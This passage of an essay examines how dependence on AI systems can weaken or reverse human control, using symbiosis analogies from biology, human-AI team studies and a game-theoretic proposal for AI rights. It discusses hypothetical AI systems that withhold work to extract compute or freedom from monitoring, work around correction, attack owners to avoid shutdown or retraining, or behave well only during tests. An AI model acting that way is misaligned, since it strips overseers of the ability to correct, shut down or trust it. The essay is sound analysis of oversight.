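Not every lost skill is worth saving, because a fallback doesn't have to be the old way of doing the work. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because they can treat many of those complications with newer methods. But there is still a surgeon in the room who can respond when the first method fails. A clinic that relies on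 AI to read its scans also needs someone or something that can read them when the AI can't.

### Telling weakened control from reversed control

Good evidence of weakened control would be an organisation that knows its system is doing harm, has the authority and means to stop it, and leaves it running because it won't accept the consequences of stopping. Investigators could record how long this goes on and how much harm the organisation tolerates. If a hospital would have switched off its scheduling software over ten missed appointments a week in 2026 but tolerates a hundred in 2030, its control has probably weakened. Drills in which staff work without the AI would give earlier warning by showing whether they were getting slower or less accurate before anything went wrong. Drills could also help separate the reasons Barrett and colleagues list, because managers who still refuse to stop a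 harmful system after a successful drill are protecting something other than the service.

A claim that dependence has reversed control requires evidence of a demand. Suppose a software company tells a hospital that it will end the service unless the hospital hands over its patients' records, and the hospital agrees. If the hospital would have refused had another supplier been available, the company controls the hospital to that extent. An AI system itself would hold such control only if it withheld its work, or did it badly, until people gave it something, such as more computing power or freedom from monitoring.

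Kaczynski's prediction describes a harder case, in which people accept every decision a machine makes because they can't manage without it. The machine wouldn't have to threaten anyone. One way to test for this would be to change the machine's instructions and watch the results. If a city told its purchasing system to favour local firms and the orders moved to local firms, the city would still be in control, even if it could never switch the system off. If the orders didn't move, the cause might be a fault that nobody understood any longer, and the city would have lost control without anything else gaining it. But if the system kept directing money towards some end that nobody had chosen, worked around each attempt to correct it, and stayed in use only because the city couldn't run without it, then it would have changed, in Butler's terms, from a servant into something close to a master.

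## Symbiosis between people and machines

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that people and computers could be partners, whereas the scholar in Butler's novel could imagine machines only as servants or masters. The paper's model was the fig tree and the small wasp that pollinates it. The wasp's larva lives in the tree's ovary and depends on it for food, and the tree can't reproduce without the wasp because no other insect pollinates it.

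### Licklider's division of labour

In Licklider's partnership, people would set the goals, propose hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also deal with situations that are each very rare but together too common to ignore. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot the graphs and do the other routine work that fills the time between decisions.

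Licklider got the idea of human-computer symbiosis partly from a record he kept of his working hours in 1957. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For example, he once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. Each had measured the noise differently, so he calculated for several hours to make the results comparable, and then saw the answer in seconds. If preparation takes 85% of a 40-hour week, six hours are left for thought. If a computer took over nine-tenths of the preparation, he could do the same work in 9.4 hours.

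This record covers one man, who admitted that the sample was inadequate and that keeping records soon became his main activity. His more interesting finding may be that he had been choosing problems largely by how much clerical work they needed.

Licklider also noticed that people gave computers a list of steps but gave colleagues a goal. People don't usually write down every turn before leaving Boston for Los Angeles, for example. He expected computers to accept goals too. A person who sets a computer a goal has to keep checking where it is going, because they haven't chosen the route by specifying every step.

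Licklider's partnership between people and computers is less equal than the one between the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. People set goals for the computer, which would lose nothing if they stopped using it. The tree doesn't set goals for the wasp, and each would die out without the other.

Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last forever. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines would eventually dominate thinking. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone could do much of the military's problem solving by 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

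### Whether the team beats the better partner

Licklider predicted that a person and a computer working together would think much more effectively than a person alone. A team can pass that test fairly easily if the computer is good. Outperforming whichever partner is better at the task is harder, and many teams fail to do it.

The standard evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teaming up tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Teams also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text.

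Later trials with chatbots support the same conclusion. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. Members of the public did much worse in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean, Payne and colleagues. Given the full description of a case, the chatbots alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same chatbots named one less than 35% of the time, partly because they left out details the chatbot needed.

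Both trials used models that are now well out of date. Better models would raise the team's score, but going by Vaccaro's pattern, they would also make it harder for a person to add anything. Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor overrules it in 15. If she corrects five of its mistakes and changes ten of its right answers to wrong ones, the team gets 85 right. She improves on the model only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, and models make fewer mistakes for her to correct each year.

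This weakens the argument that keeping a person in charge makes the work better, but not the argument from control. A doctor who loses five cases in a hundred on ordinary days may still be worth having if she would notice that the system had begun to favour the cheapest treatment. A test on ordinary cases wouldn't measure that benefit. But a hospital under pressure may well drop her, because the lost cases are easier to see in its accounts than the benefit is.

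### How a soybean plant limits its bacteria

Licklider called symbiosis cooperative, though the dictionary definition he quoted requires only that two dissimilar organisms live together in close association. Biologists often use the word in this wider sense, which covers both parasitism, in which one partner gains at the other's expense, and mutualism, in which both gain. So calling a relationship symbiotic doesn't establish who benefits or who is in control.

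Soybeans depend on bacteria that could easily exploit them. The bacteria, called rhizobia, live in small lumps on the roots called nodules. There they fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use, but this takes energy they could use to reproduce. Several strains usually share a plant, and the plant can't reliably keep out strains that fix nothing. Such a strain could live off the sugar the plant provides in return for the other strains' nitrogen.

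In 2003 a team of biologists reported what happens to root bacteria that stop supplying their host plant with nitrogen. They took a strain that normally fixes nitrogen and replaced the air around it with argon and oxygen, leaving only enough nitrogen for about 1% of the usual fixation. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots, and to single nodules. In all three experiments, the bacteria deprived of nitrogen reproduced only about half as well as bacteria of the same strain in ordinary air.

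The single-nodule experiment is the most informative because both groups of bacteria lived on the same plant. The team picked two nodules of equal size, put a small chamber round each, and ran different gases through them for ten days. Within 48 hours, the nodule that had stopped fixing nitrogen was letting in less oxygen through a barrier that the plant regulates. The team calculated that even 1% of normal fixing would have given the bacteria enough nitrogen to quadruple in the ten days, so a nitrogen shortage in the bacteria is unlikely to explain the result.

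Biologists call this a sanction. Unlike Paul's threat to the Guild, it works even if the victim can't foresee it. Like Butterfield's culling, it changes which bacteria leave descendants. Suppose half the bacteria in a field fix no nitrogen and leave half as many descendants as the others. After five generations of plants, they would make up about 3% of the bacteria.

The plant can also adjust the sanction. Kiers (2006) set the bacteria's nitrogen fixation at about 1, 17, 33, 50 and 100% of its potential, and found that bacteria did better the more they fixed. Sanctions became harsher when the plants received nitrate, another source of nitrogen. Emerson's theory would predict the same pattern between two people. A plant with a second source depends less on its bacteria and can do without more of them.

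Yet bacteria that fix little nitrogen are still common. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* offers one reason. DNA tests on wild lupines showed that different strains often share a nodule. Because the plant restricts a nodule as a whole, a strain that fixes little can escape restriction by sharing a nodule with one that fixes more. Bacteria might also alter the plant's chemistry to thrive whether or not they help the plant.

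### Plasmids that kill the cells they leave

A soybean can restrict a nodule because it loses little by doing so, but losing a plasmid, a small piece of DNA separate from the main chromosome, can kill a bacterium. Many plasmids carry genes for both a poison and an antidote. *A mathematician’s guide to plasmids* explains that the antidote breaks down faster. A cell with the plasmid keeps making antidote, but a daughter cell that doesn't inherit the plasmid soon runs out, and the leftover poison kills it.

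Until recently this was partly guesswork. *Post-segregational Killing and Phage Inhibition Are Not Mediated by Cell Death* argued that there was little evidence of killing at natural doses of the poison. Fraikin and Van Melderen (2024), in *Single-cell evidence for plasmid addiction mediated by toxin–antitoxin systems*, then observed it directly. They attached a glowing marker to a plasmid in the gut bacterium *E. coli* and followed about 30,000 cell divisions with the poison and antidote genes on the plasmid and about 30,000 without them. Cells lost the plasmid about 30 times in each group. Those that lost the version with the poison grew into long threads, a sign of damaged DNA.

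Without the two genes, 0.09% of cells lost the plasmid each generation, which would leave half of them without it after about 770 generations. With the genes, the loss was too small to detect. Fraikin and Van Melderen also used an enzyme to destroy the plasmid throughout a culture. Cells that lost the harmless version grew as well as before, but losing the poisonous one cut the number of survivors by 68%. Some survivors had repaired their DNA.

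The cells didn't need the plasmid until it carried the poison, so dependence isn't evidence of benefit. A software company could create the same kind of dependence by encrypting a customer's records and deleting the key when the subscription ends. The customer would gain nothing from the encryption but would lose its records by cancelling. Anyone who oversees an AI system could ask how much of the harm from shutting it down would come from losing useful work, and how much from obstacles the supplier added to discourage people from leaving.

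### A wasp that needs its bacteria

A host can also come to depend on bacteria that do no useful work for it and make no poison. *Asobara tabida* is a small wasp that lays its eggs in fruit fly larvae, and bacteria called *Wolbachia* live in its cells. In *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp* (2001), Dedeine and colleagues examined 13 populations and found the bacteria in every wasp. When they removed the bacteria with antibiotics, the females could not produce mature eggs.

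The antibiotics might have damaged the eggs directly, so the researchers also treated *Asobara citri*, a close relative that has no *Wolbachia*. Its egg production didn't change.

The wasp may have become dependent by adapting to a nuisance. *Wolbachia and the insect immune system* describes a proposed history in which the bacteria suppressed the normal death of cells in the wasp's ovaries. Developing eggs need some of that cell death, so the wasp evolved a stronger signal for it. Without the bacteria, the stronger signal kills too many cells. An office could have the same problem with an AI system that raises nine false alarms for every real one. Its staff would learn to ignore most alarms, and they would keep ignoring them after a more accurate system replaced it, even though most alarms would then be real.

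Dependence also varies within the species. According to *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis*, wasps of a French strain make no eggs without the bacteria, whereas those of a Canadian strain make a few that die early. The wasp carries three strains of *Wolbachia*, only one of which it needs to make eggs. Researchers removed the other two with a moderate dose of antibiotics and kept the resulting wasps breeding for about 100 generations.

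### Trade in place of threats

Unlike bacteria and wasps, future AI systems might be able to make bargains. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people would be safer if they let AI systems do so, by giving them the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They mean systems that plan well, have goals their owners don't share, and are powerful enough that neither they nor people could be sure of winning a fight.

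By law such a system would be its owner's property, and the owner could delete it. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each side can attack the other or leave it alone, where an attack by people includes shutting the system down or retraining it. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a third of what they would have got by holding back.

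Threats of punishment don't deter the AI, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A promise not to switch it off is hard to believe, since people who expect the AI to grow stronger have a reason to strike while they can still win. No court could enforce a peace treaty, because the winner of a war could get rid of the court.

Courts can enforce small bargains, though, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have won by attacking at the start, and the two can keep trading.

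Salib and Goldstein do not discount future gains, and say that doing so would generally just mean more deals. But if each deal is worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the value must fall by less than 0.06% from one deal to the next. That is plausible with thousands of deals a day, but much less so with one large deal a year.

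Each side must also expect the other to trade. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 to a side if the other trades too, and nothing if the other attacks. That side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think granting the AI rights would help by showing it what people intend to do.

Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence comes from dealings between people, where neither side could copy itself or expect the other's work to become worthless.

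### When people have little to offer

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing an AI wants. They think it could be a long time before that happens because of comparative advantage, which they illustrate with the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would miss out on $500 of paid work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its computers while it did something more valuable.

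The lawyer hires help because she is short of time. An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to be short of chips or energy than time. If it lacks chips, it can gain by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. If it lacks energy, it may do better to take people's energy and let them starve, as Salib and Goldstein say.

Even if chips are scarce, the work AIs offer people may not pay enough to live on. Comparative advantage shows only that some wage would benefit both sides. If an hour of human maintenance frees chip time worth $2 to the AI, it won't pay more than $2, even if the worker needs $5 an hour for food and rent. Salib and Goldstein reply that chips might become valuable enough to make the pay excellent. That could happen, provided nobody builds a robot that does the maintenance for less.

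Trade could also break down well before people ran out of things to sell. Salib and Goldstein's result holds only if nobody knows which deal will be the last. An AI that expected exactly 1,000 more deals would value them at 3,000 but could get 5,000 by attacking, and people who foresaw this could attack first.

For similar reasons, Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities. They would also make the other rights conditional on good behaviour, so trade wouldn't completely replace threats. An AI with money and contracts would have something to lose besides its existence, and a court could match the size of a fine to the offence. This may be the best part of the proposal, because it gives people an adjustable sanction similar to the soybean's.

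The proposal makes most sense if people have already failed to build a machine that accepts shutdown. An AI of the kind Thornley proposes, with no preference between a longer and a shorter life, would have much less reason to attack its owner, so giving it property could add a risk without removing one.

### Using the comparison in oversight

The fig tree and the soybean give an overseer reason to ask what each side needs from the other. For example, a hospital that depends on its scheduling software might find that the supplier gets half its income from hospitals in the same group. Together, the hospitals could demand a repair that none of them could get alone.

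Biology also suggests ways to correct a system without stopping all of it. The warehouse owner who would lose 12 by switching off her robot might lose only 0.3 if forty smaller ones shared the work and she switched off the worst. She would have to know which one was at fault, which is difficult if they work on the same orders, just as it is difficult for a plant to identify the worst bacterial strain when several share a nodule. Unlike bacteria, which can't anticipate a sanction, an AI system may also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

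Repair is often better than putting up with a fault or ending the relationship. Researchers could remove two strains of *Wolbachia* from a wasp and keep the third because they had tested which one the wasp needed. If an institution knew which parts of its AI system it could do without, it could remove one of them the same day it was found to be harmful. Without that knowledge, it may have to either keep the whole system or shut it all down.

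The comparison with symbiosis is a poor guide to who can leave the relationship. A fig and its wasp cannot leave each other, but the Pentagon replaced Claude within months, and a company can withdraw a model from its customers. A nurse whose hospital has adopted an AI system may be unable to avoid it without giving up her job.

Copying also makes a large difference. A soybean's sanction works because bacteria that fix nitrogen leave more descendants. A hospital that restricts a faulty AI model affects only its own copy, while thousands of others keep running elsewhere, and the developer decides what the next version will be like.

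Someone decides how people and machines divide their work, unlike a fig tree and a wasp. Licklider wrote that "men" would set the goals but didn't say which men. If software fills every shift at lower cost by giving the nurses worse hours, the managers and the supplier may both call this a successful partnership. The nurses depend on the software as much as anyone, but they had no part in choosing its goals.
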